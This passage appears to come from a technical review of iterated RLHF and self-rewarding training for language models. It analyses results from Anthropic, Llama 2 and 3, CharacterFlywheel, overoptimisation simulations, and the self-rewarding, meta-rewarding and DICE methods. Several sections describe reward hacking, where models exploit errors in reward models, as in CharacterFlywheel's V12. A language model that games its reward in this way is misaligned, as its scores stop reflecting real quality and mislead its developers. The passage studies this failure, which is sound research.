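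Crowdworkers clearly preferred the weekly-updated model to one trained only on the first two parts. But the weekly-updated model had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained two models with the same settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three parts. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on all three parts.

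This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than an equal number of comparisons of the initial model's answers. It is only weak evidence about how many updates are worthwhile, because all the weekly data was added as one block and another third of the mixture came from filtering an untuned model's answers. There was also only one run of each kind. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the model.

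### Llama 2: rejection sampling, then PPO

In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea on a much larger scale to Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chat model. They collected about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and recorded which answer was better and by how much. Before tuning each new version, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's answers, since a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it has seen. After the initial SFT, Meta tuned five successive versions, V1 to V5.

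Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. The latest model generates $K$ answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes a training example, as in SFT. Unlike DPO, this method does not directly lower the probability of the rejected answers.

A simple case shows why repeating it can pay. Suppose a good answer has probability $p$, the reward model always recognises it, and the model learns to reproduce the selected answers exactly. One round then raises the probability to

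$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $K=10$, the probability rises to 9.6% after one round and 63.4% after two. A single round with $K=100$ also gives 63.4%, but takes 100 answers per prompt instead of 20. In general, $R$ rounds with $K$ answers each have the same effect as one round with $K^R$ answers. Real fine-tuning follows this rule less exactly, and the reward model's errors also build up over the rounds.

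After V4, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes one answer per prompt, and the reward model scores it, less a penalty for departing from the original model. PPO then adjusts the model and has it write new answers. To keep any single adjustment small, it maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

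Here $\rho$ is a token's probability under the model being adjusted, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better the result was than expected, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Meta set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so raising the probability of a token with positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. Training took 200 to 400 such iterations, or about 18 to 37 hours for the 70B model at the reported 330 seconds each.

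Rejection sampling draws every answer in a round from the model as it was at the start of that round, while PPO keeps drawing new answers from the model as it is updated. A PPO run is therefore much like hundreds of tiny on-policy rounds, except that the reward model stays frozen. From V5 onwards, Meta ran rejection sampling first and then PPO on the resulting checkpoint.

Only the 70B model was trained by rejection sampling on its own answers. The smaller models were trained to imitate the 70B model's selected answers, which were off-policy for them. The five versions of the 7B model therefore came from a different kind of training than the five versions of the 70B.

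The rounds also caused some damage, as V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Each version started again from the base model, and up to V3 it learned only from samples of the version just before, so a skill that was rare in V2's selected answers would have been hard for V3 to pick up. Touvron and colleagues then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but give no figures.

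Meta tracked Llama 2-Chat's improvement across versions by its win rate against ChatGPT. With Meta's own reward models as judges, the win rate passed 50% on both helpfulness and safety after V3. It was lower with GPT-4 as judge, but still above 60% for the latest version. Human evaluators saw almost no difference between the two models. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the 70B Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and so lost 32.5%.

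The reward-model figures probably overstate the quality of the later versions, because Meta also used reward scores to choose among candidate models within each version, and selecting on a score tends to inflate it. Touvron and colleagues knew of this risk, so they checked their results with another reward model, trained on public preference data, and found no divergence. The human evaluations compare finished models with competitors, so they don't measure how much each version added.

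Labels in later rounds were also weaker if successive answers became more alike. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs in which one answer was "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those in which the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. But its accuracy was still rising as Meta added data, and Touvron and colleagues thought more annotation could improve it further.

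*RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that repeated RLHF can bring large gains, but notes that their data, models and training details were not fully available. Outsiders therefore could not easily check the results.

### Llama 3: harder prompts and recent pairs

For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale. Meta ran six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO, and many of the answers for SFT came from rejection sampling. Annotators compared new answers in every round, and Meta asked them to write more complex prompts as the model improved.

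Harder prompts can give a model room to improve again once it does well on easy ones. By the variance rule of the previous section, an ideal round initially raises the expected reward about five times as fast on a prompt where the model succeeds half the time as on one where it succeeds 95% of the time. A developer who keeps raising the difficulty could see gains continue long after they had stopped on the original prompts. The six rounds therefore don't show what happens when a developer repeats the same task.

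Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the most recent batches for DPO. Old comparisons remain useful for the reward model because it has to rank answers of every quality, but in DPO they may correct mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

The main benchmark results cover only the finished models, so they do not show what the sixth round added to the fifth. During the same stage, Meta taught the models to use tools and worked on their coding and reasoning. It also used the 405B flagship to improve the smaller models.

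### CharacterFlywheel: fifteen generations of a social chatbot

Meta has since published much fuller results for a different kind of chat model, which plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of this model. The aim was to increase engagement, so a gain here means people used the chatbot more, which is not necessarily good for them.

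After each release, the team gathered conversations from users and testers, and annotators compared alternative answers. The team updated its reward models with these comparisons, then trained the next language model with SFT on the best-scoring answers, a little DPO, and reinforcement learning.

Before the public launch in July 2024, the team relied mainly on human comparisons. Evaluators preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Gains this small could easily be noise, but the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7, which suggests real progress overall.

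From V8 on, the team ran seven-day live tests in which one randomly chosen group of users got the new model and another kept the current one. Breadth measures how regularly the average user engaged during the week. Depth measures how much users engaged, counting only those who engaged at all. The table gives the percentage change in each measure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, and the share of prompts on which the reward model rated the new version's answer above the old one's.

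| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
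| V13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of these eight versions have positive estimates for both measures, but only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) have intervals that exclude zero for both. These results are weaker than Nie and colleagues' claim that seven versions gained on both. V9 clearly gained only in breadth and V15 only in depth. V8 made no detectable difference, and V12 reduced depth.

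Still, there is no sign that gains faded after the first few rounds. The largest gain in depth came with the thirteenth generation and the largest in breadth with the fourteenth. A seven-day test may partly measure novelty, but that would apply to earlier versions too.

According to Nie and colleagues, V12 failed because training had exploited errors in the reward model. Its win rate was the highest of any version on user prompts but fell below 50% on internal prompts. They concluded that reward-model win rates should stay below 65%. They say that later versions kept to this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and was one of the most successful versions. V11 had also passed 65% and done well. The wide gap between V12's two win rates looks like a better warning sign, although a single failure is weak evidence for a rule.

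They also tested how quickly reward models go out of date. The next table shows how often reward models agreed with annotators on four batches of comparisons from 2024. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Latest batch in the training data | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sept. | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 Oct. | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
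| 18 Nov. | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 Dec. | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward models predicted annotators' preferences with only 56% to 62% accuracy on batches collected after the models were trained, when the comparisons used existing conversations. When annotators talked with the chat model themselves, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%, so some reward models were no better than guessing.

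The December model did about as well on the newest batch as on the oldest, so the later batches were not simply harder. Anthropic's final reward model, by contrast, did worse on newer data even though its training had included some. Meta's older reward models seem to have lacked information that only the new comparisons could supply. It is less clear what that information was, because the language model's answers, its users' prompts and the product itself had all changed. Pairs from one batch may also share annotation quirks that a reward model can learn.

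### Separating repetition from everything else

Several of the gains in the live tests had little to do with another round of preference tuning. V9 was the first version to let users ask for images, and Nie and colleagues attribute its entire gain, 1.7% in breadth, to this feature. V10 began to offer images unprompted, which they describe as the main source of its gain.

The team also changed its training method from an online form of DPO to GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. In a test with the same starting checkpoint and data, breadth was 1.5% higher with GRPO than with online DPO.

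The underlying model probably also changed. Nie and colleagues name Llama 3.1 70B as their starting checkpoint, but V1 came out in March 2024, four months before Meta released that model. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, jumped from 72.3% to 80.3% at V3, soon after the release of Llama 3, and from 79.5% to 83.2% at V8, soon after the release of Llama 3.1. Preference tuning for chat is unlikely to have added so much knowledge.

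One of their experiments does isolate a part of what a new round brings. Starting from the same checkpoint, the team ran reinforcement learning once with prompts from the latest model's conversations and once with prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Since these prompts include the conversation so far, they contain the latest model's own earlier replies, so the model was practising on situations it would really meet. The result supports refreshing prompts. Like Anthropic's comparison, though, it does not vary the number of rounds. (A controlled simulation, described in the next section, tests the refreshing of reward models more directly.)

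Meta's teams also trained several candidates per version and released the best, while a typical academic study trains each round once and reports the result. Choosing the best of several attempts can produce steady progress even when the average attempt adds little. The continued gains at Anthropic and Meta therefore show that a well-funded cycle of new labels, new prompts and selection can keep working for many rounds, but not that repetition alone would.

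Llama 3.1 Instruct models have already been through Meta's six rounds of tuning. Even so, the 8B version scored higher after each of the three further rounds that Tsai and colleagues ran. GPT-4o, their annotator, may have preferred different things from Meta's annotators, so that Meta's tuning had left much room for improvement by GPT-4o's standards. The evidence for this is only indirect, because they did not run the same three rounds on a Llama model without Meta's six.

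## A controlled simulation of four RLHF rounds

At Anthropic and Meta, the prompts, data and training methods changed between rounds, so it is unclear how much repetition itself contributed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) removed most of these changes by simulating four complete rounds, with a large reward model in place of human annotators. They wanted to know whether further rounds prevent overoptimisation, the main weakness of RLHF, or only delay it.

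### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it gives some poor answers high scores. A language model trained against it will shift towards those answers as well as good ones. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires true quality to fall. Lambert says that training usually appears to be going well while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. The model may write long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than before. Bai and colleagues saw an early sign of overoptimisation when the scores of their two reward models diverged.

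Measuring the effect properly takes many judgments of true quality, and Lambert puts the cost of a serious human data effort at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reduced this cost by treating the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

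With reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model before tuning and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$, with a reward of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. If training continues to 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, the entire gain is gone.

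Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. If $a$ is 0.3 and a better reward model lowers $b$ from 0.09 to 0.075, the peak moves from a KL of 106 to 403, and its height rises from 0.93 to 1.51. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore make much more training worthwhile, which is the purpose of a new round of comparisons.

### Four rounds without people

Wolf and colleagues built on an open version of this design from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). The language model was a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, after SFT on 10,000 example answers. Most proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million. The gold model had 7 billion and was trained on human preferences.

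1. The current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. A new proxy, starting from the same small checkpoint every time, trained on the comparisons for five epochs.
3. PPO optimised the language model against the proxy for 6,000 steps.
4. Every 300 steps, the proxy and the gold model both scored answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

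In the algorithm as Wolf and colleagues write it, every round uses the same 1,000 instructions, so later rounds add new answers but no new prompts. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 processor, plus 18 hours for the gold model's scoring. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, far more than usual.

They varied three parts of the procedure. They plot gold reward against KL divergence from the SFT model and give few individual values. The table summarises their findings.

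| What they varied | Option | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds' comparisons together | Highest, especially at a KL of 50 to 200 |
| | An equal sample from each round, 1,000 in total | Positive even at high KL; slightly above the latest round only |
| | Latest round only | Positive even at high KL |
| Reward model | Latest only | About as good as averaging |
| | Average score of all rounds' models | No clear gain at 70M; close to the best method at 160M |
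| | Lowest score among all rounds' models | Also close to the best method at 160M |
| | One model with averaged weights | Little different from the average score |
| Starting point | SFT model | Best and most reliable |
| | Latest model | No higher than zero in rounds three and four |
| | Blend of the last starting point and the latest model | Rises on average, but stays below restarting from SFT |

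A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, because only differences between scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula. Wolf and colleagues do not say where zero lies on their scale, so whether a curve rises or falls matters more than whether its values are positive or negative.

### More comparisons, or better ones?

In round one, the gold reward fell steeply once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. By round four, this collapse no longer occurred with any of the three ways of combining the data, as long as the language model restarted from SFT.

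The runs that used only the latest comparisons give the clearest evidence that fresh answers help. Their fourth proxy learned from 1,000 comparisons, as the first did, and the language model started from the same checkpoint. The main difference was that a tuned model had written the answers being compared. Those answers would have included ones that earlier proxies overrated, so the new proxy could learn to score them lower. Bai and colleagues had found something similar with crowdworkers, but here the annotator's standards stayed fixed. The evidence is limited because Wolf and colleagues had enough compute for only four seeds of this configuration.

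Sampling equally from all rounds, while keeping the total at 1,000, did slightly better than using the latest round alone. The older comparisons may have helped because a model that restarts from SFT begins by writing ordinary answers again. Allowing the same prompt to appear more than once in the sample made little difference.

Keeping all the comparisons gave the proxy 4,000 by round four. Since the equal sample drew on the same rounds, the further gain probably came from having more data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. The threshold may be different for Pythia, but the first proxy probably had too little data, and part of the improvement over four rounds may have come simply from correcting that shortage.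 Labeling 4,000 pairs from the SFT model and running a single round could test this, but Wolf and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Old reward models as a safeguard

A developer can also keep the old reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues tested combined scores in a single round, training five proxies on the same comparisons with different seeds and optimising the lowest of the five scores. With a small KL penalty, this prevented overoptimisation, because an answer's score was inflated only if all five proxies overrated it.

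Wolf and colleagues combined proxies from successive rounds, each trained on different answers. At 70 million parameters, neither averaging the proxies' scores nor averaging their weights clearly improved on using the latest proxy alone. Averaging keeps part of each old mistake. For example, if the first proxy overrates some trick by four points and three later ones score it correctly, the average still overrates it by one point. Using the lowest of the four scores would remove that error, but it would also keep any unfairly low score that an old proxy gives to a good answer unlike those it was trained on.

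With 160-million-parameter proxies, using either the average or the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling all the data. The advantage of pooling may therefore shrink further with the much larger reward models that companies use. Pooling makes reward-model training longer with each round, while combining scores requires running every old proxy during PPO.

### Restarting or continuing

Restarting from SFT worked best in these experiments. Anthropic's weekly models had also restarted from a common checkpoint. The alternative is to continue from the latest model, or to blend its weights with those of the previous starting point:

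$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}.$$

Here $\theta_k^{\text{start}}$ are the weights at the start of round $k$, and $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$ are the weights at the end of the previous round. With $\eta=1$, training continues from the latest model.

Runs that continued from the latest model overoptimised in rounds one and two and never recovered; their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Runs that restarted from SFT improved every round with the same kind of sampled data, so the data did not cause the failure. Wolf and colleagues write that the final round beat the earlier ones for every method, which cannot be right for the runs that continued from the latest model. Blending steadily improved the average, but the seeds with the worst early damage did not recover.

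Wolf and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which fits the variance rule. Restarting restores that variety, and the reward model retains what it learned in earlier rounds. But the language model has to start over each time, so gains in its own weights don't accumulate. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* reports a related contrast with DPO, where a trait stopped growing from cycle to cycle once each cycle restarted from the initial model.

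Continuing from the latest model may still be reasonable in some settings. These runs were long, and their KL penalty was only 0.0001 per unit of KL, which lowers the reward by just 0.02 points at a KL of 200. The small penalty used by Coste and colleagues was 0.01, a hundred times as large, and most of their runs had half as many PPO steps. A developer who stopped round one near its peak would start round two from a much better model. Wolf and colleagues themselves stress early stopping for anyone who does not restart. Tsai and colleagues' Llama run continued from the latest model with a more cautious method and improved in all three rounds.

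### Why the gains faded

Even with the best method, each round added less than the one before, and Wolf and colleagues concluded that gains began to plateau after round three. They ran only four rounds, so the evidence for a plateau is a single step, from the third round to the fourth. The results are good evidence that gains diminish, but weak evidence that a fifth or tenth round would add nothing.

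When every round restarts from SFT, only a better proxy can improve the result. This explains the diminishing gains, because another round can add little once the proxy closely matches the gold model. The ceiling is whatever 6,000 steps of PPO could achieve with the gold model itself as the reward. Wolf and colleagues do not report such a run, which would have shown how close round four came to that ceiling.

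The proxies did keep getting closer to the gold model, but some overoptimisation remained after four rounds whatever the method. Average scores can hide such errors, because optimisation seeks out the rare answers with the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy scores $r$ and gold scores $g$, after scaling both to mean 0 and variance 1. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

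$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)],$$

where $r'$ and $g'$ are further independent draws of each score, and $k$ is near 1 for similar scores and near 0 for distant ones. In every round, the discrepancy grew again once the language model had moved past the kind of answers in the proxy's training data. It grew fastest in round one. (The measure has a blind spot, as it ignores which answer got which score. A proxy that ranked everything backwards could still score a perfect zero if the scores were spread symmetrically.)

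In a forum summary of their work, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues predicted that repeated RLHF would reduce one kind of error and leave another. The error that remains is random noise in the proxy, which makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy score. If the true reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra proxy point brings half a point of real improvement on average. Noise of this sort never makes the gold reward fall. The gold reward falls only when the proxy goes wrong on answers unlike its training data, and fresh comparisons can correct this because they cover those answers. The simulation fits the prediction, since the collapse disappeared and a smaller gap remained, but it did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

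Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are less optimistic in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*. They note that a language model's answers become training data for the next reward model, so changes in the language model also steer the reward model. They conclude that the loop can collapse because standard RLHF leaves this effect out of its gradient. Four rounds with restarts and a perfectly consistent annotator may be too mild a test to show such a collapse.

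### From small models to large ones

Wolf and colleagues justify using a small Pythia model by citing Gao and colleagues, who compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters in a single round. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This supports using a small model, but the comparison covers only a fivefold difference in size, and Llama 2-Chat 70B is about 170 times larger than the Pythia model. The 6B model also gained less from tuning than the 1.2B model, which is consistent with better starting models having less room to improve. This is only indirect evidence about training history, because the two models differed in size and not in earlier preference tuning.

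The simulated reward models are less representative of those used in practice. They were tiny and had only 1,000 new comparisons per round, far fewer than Anthropic or Meta collected. Larger reward models and more data both reduce overoptimisation, so a company's first round would probably do much less damage than the simulated one, and later rounds would have less to repair. The ranking of the methods could also change, as it began to at 160 million parameters.

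The simulated annotator is too consistent. According to Coste and colleagues, human annotators typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time, so they also ran experiments with a quarter of the gold labels flipped. When they used proxies to pick the best of many answers, combining five proxies improved on a single one by up to about 75% with these noisy labels, compared with 30% with clean ones. Wolf and colleagues describe no such noise, so old reward models might be more useful with realistic labels than they found.

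The simulation treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, but the gold model is a 7B reward model trained on human preferences, so it is itself a proxy with faults that a language model can exploit. People might therefore see some of the rise in gold reward over the rounds as overoptimisation.

Every run started from the same Pythia checkpoint, so the study cannot explain why one model family improves for longer than another. It does show that results can vary widely within one family. The same model improved in every round or failed from the second round on, depending on where each round started. Even with identical settings, some seeds led to far more damage than others.

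## Models that judge their own answers

In the experiments described so far, the language model learned from the preferences of crowdworkers, GPT-4o or a gold reward model. A model can also grade its own answers and train on the grades. This needs no new human labels, so a developer could in principle run any number of rounds, but the main published runs stop after two to four, and in some of them the model gets worse before then.

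### Llama 2 70B as its own annotator

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They then repeated the following steps.

1. The current model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model, now acting as annotator (a self-judge), grades each answer out of five. The rubric has one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It grades every answer three times, and the average counts.
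3. The answer with the highest grade becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest grade the rejected one. If all grades are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

The paper reports three iterations, but only the last two are rounds of preference tuning. The first model, M1, was trained with SFT alone, and M2 was the first trained with DPO.

| Model | Training | New pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Self-judge's agreement with human rankings |
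|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | SFT | none | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| M2 | First DPO round | 3,964 | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| M3 | Second DPO round | 6,942 | 20.44% | 81.7% |

Both rounds added about 5 points. At win rates this low, the standard error of a difference is below 2 points, so both gains are probably real. But the win rates are not adjusted for length, and M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, so length may explain part of the improvement, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, each later model also had a larger advantage over an SFT baseline, although the researchers themselves were the evaluators.

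The gains were mostly in writing, role-play and general knowledge. Mathematics and reasoning hardly improved, and the GSM8K score fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round.

The self-judge became slightly more accurate even though it saw no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself a matter of following instructions, so it improves along with everything else. They measured this on human-written answers, however, and a self-judge may find it harder to rank its own later answers, which resemble one another more. They expected the improvement to level off eventually but did not run a third DPO round. (The convergence theorem of Fu and colleagues does not settle the matter, because it does not cover written grades.)

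### Training the judging skill too

The method just described does not train the model on pairs of better and worse gradings. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) attributes early saturation to this and adds a third role, the meta-judge. The model grades each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, it compares its written gradings two at a time and decides which follows the rubric better. The best and worst gradings form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

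Wu and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned, and gave it a short SFT on grading examples. They then ran four DPO rounds, each with 5,000 new prompts. The first two rounds trained both answering and judging, and the last two trained only on pairs of answers. To keep answers from getting longer, they preferred the shortest answer among those with nearly the best grade and rejected the longest among those with nearly the worst. Average length stayed at about 2,000 characters.

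The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for this method and for plain self-rewarding with the same control on length.

| Method | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Both methods clearly improved the model over the four rounds. Plain self-rewarding seems to level off in round four while meta-rewarding keeps improving, but each method was run only once, and the final difference of 4 points is within the noise. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions, the final scores were 27.3% and 29.1%, each with a margin of about 2 points.

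Better judging probably didn't cause the difference either. Wu and colleagues had each self-judge pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, and checked whether GPT-4 agreed with the choice. The next table gives the rate of agreement.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| Meta-rewarding | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

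The model from each round labels the pairs for the next. The plain self-judge was least accurate after round two, yet the next round, which used its labels, produced the largest gain for that model, 4.5 points. After round three the two self-judges differed in accuracy by only 2.3 points, but their win rates diverged. Agreement on the original model's answers is evidently a poor predictor of how much the next round will help.

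### DICE: a reward taken from earlier DPO training

A model that has been through DPO already contains a reward model of sorts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it to label new pairs, and call their method DICE. Rearranging the formula for the ideal round gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big],$$

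up to a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. An answer therefore gets a high reward if the last DPO round made it more likely. DICE needs no grading prompt and gives fine-grained scores where a rubric gives whole points.

The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair. DICE subtracts from each reward a penalty proportional to the answer's length, set so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average. It also mixes in preference data from the original DPO round, which made up half of the training pairs for one model and a tenth for the other. This data, UltraFeedback, was labeled by GPT-4 rather than by people. The first round raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate by 6.3 points with both the penalty and the old data, but by only 0.6 points with neither.

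The two starting models were Zephyr-7B-beta, based on Mistral 7B, and Llama-3-8B-DPO. Both had been through SFT and one round of DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, including those for an ordinary self-judge that grades answers from 0 to 5.

| Round | Zephyr, DICE | Zephyr, self-judge | Llama, DICE | Llama, self-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.69% | 12.69% | 18.20% | 18.20% |
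| 1 | 19.03% | 15.36% | 25.08% | 20.30% |
| 2 | 20.71% | 14.14% | 27.55% | 21.80% |
| 3 | 14.02% | 13.95% | 20.61% | 16.86% |

With DICE, about three-quarters of the gain came in round one and the rest in round two. Round three reversed most of that gain, with drops of 6.7 and 6.9 points. These drops are far larger than the noise, and raw win rates also fell, so the length correction did not cause them. Training with the ordinary self-judge also made Llama worse in round three, but it barely changed Zephyr in the last two rounds.

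To explain the drop, Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that both models had already had one round of DPO, so the third round of DICE was their fourth round of DPO. They add that self-rewarding had also succeeded for only three iterations. But one of those three was SFT, and Yuan and colleagues stopped after two DPO rounds without seeing a decline. Wu and colleagues ran four rounds on a model that Meta had already tuned heavily, and it did not get worse. The earlier round of DPO may well have contributed to the drop, but the experiment did not include a model without one for comparison.

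DICE's gains may also have been limited because it used the same prompts in every round, while other studies used new ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and did not test new prompts. Wu and colleagues changed their prompts each round, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but their method differed in many other ways. New prompts come up again as a remedy with mathematics tasks.

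The formula suggests a third explanation. In round $t$, DICE compares the latest model $\pi_{t-1}$ with the one before it, $\pi_{t-2}$. Putting that reward into the formula for an ideal round gives

$$\pi_t(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y|x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y|x)}.$$

Ignoring the length penalty and the old data, an ideal round of DICE repeats the previous change to the model exactly. It moves the model further in the direction set by the original DPO round without adding information about what people want, so any mistake in that first round grows with each repetition. Real rounds only approximate this, because DICE keeps just the best and worst answers. Growing mistakes would explain an early gain followed by a fall, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since Llama also got worse with the ordinary self-judge.

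In the same study, Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained both models for two more rounds on the old UltraFeedback pairs, with no new answers. Zephyr's win rate fell sharply to 4.96%, while Llama's rose to 21.04%. Both models had previously learned from the same preference dataset by the same recipe, so their earlier preference tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. It may come from their pretraining, which differed.

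### Why similar answers teach little

Self-rewarding needs a better and a worse answer from the same model. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the pair has less to teach. The DPO gradient makes this precise. For one pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, whose derivative with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model's terms in $z$ stay constant during training, so the chain rule gives

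$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

With a reset reference, the weight $\sigma(-z)$ starts at the same value for every pair, so what the model initially learns from a pair depends on the bracketed term. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If two answers share their first 180 tokens, the gradients from those tokens cancel, and the model learns only from the tokens after that point.

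Answers that say much the same thing in different words also cancel in part, because the same weights produce both. In a simple model with $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)-\log Z(x)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of the answer's features, the bracket is exactly $\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)$. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prove a more general version:

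$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|.$$

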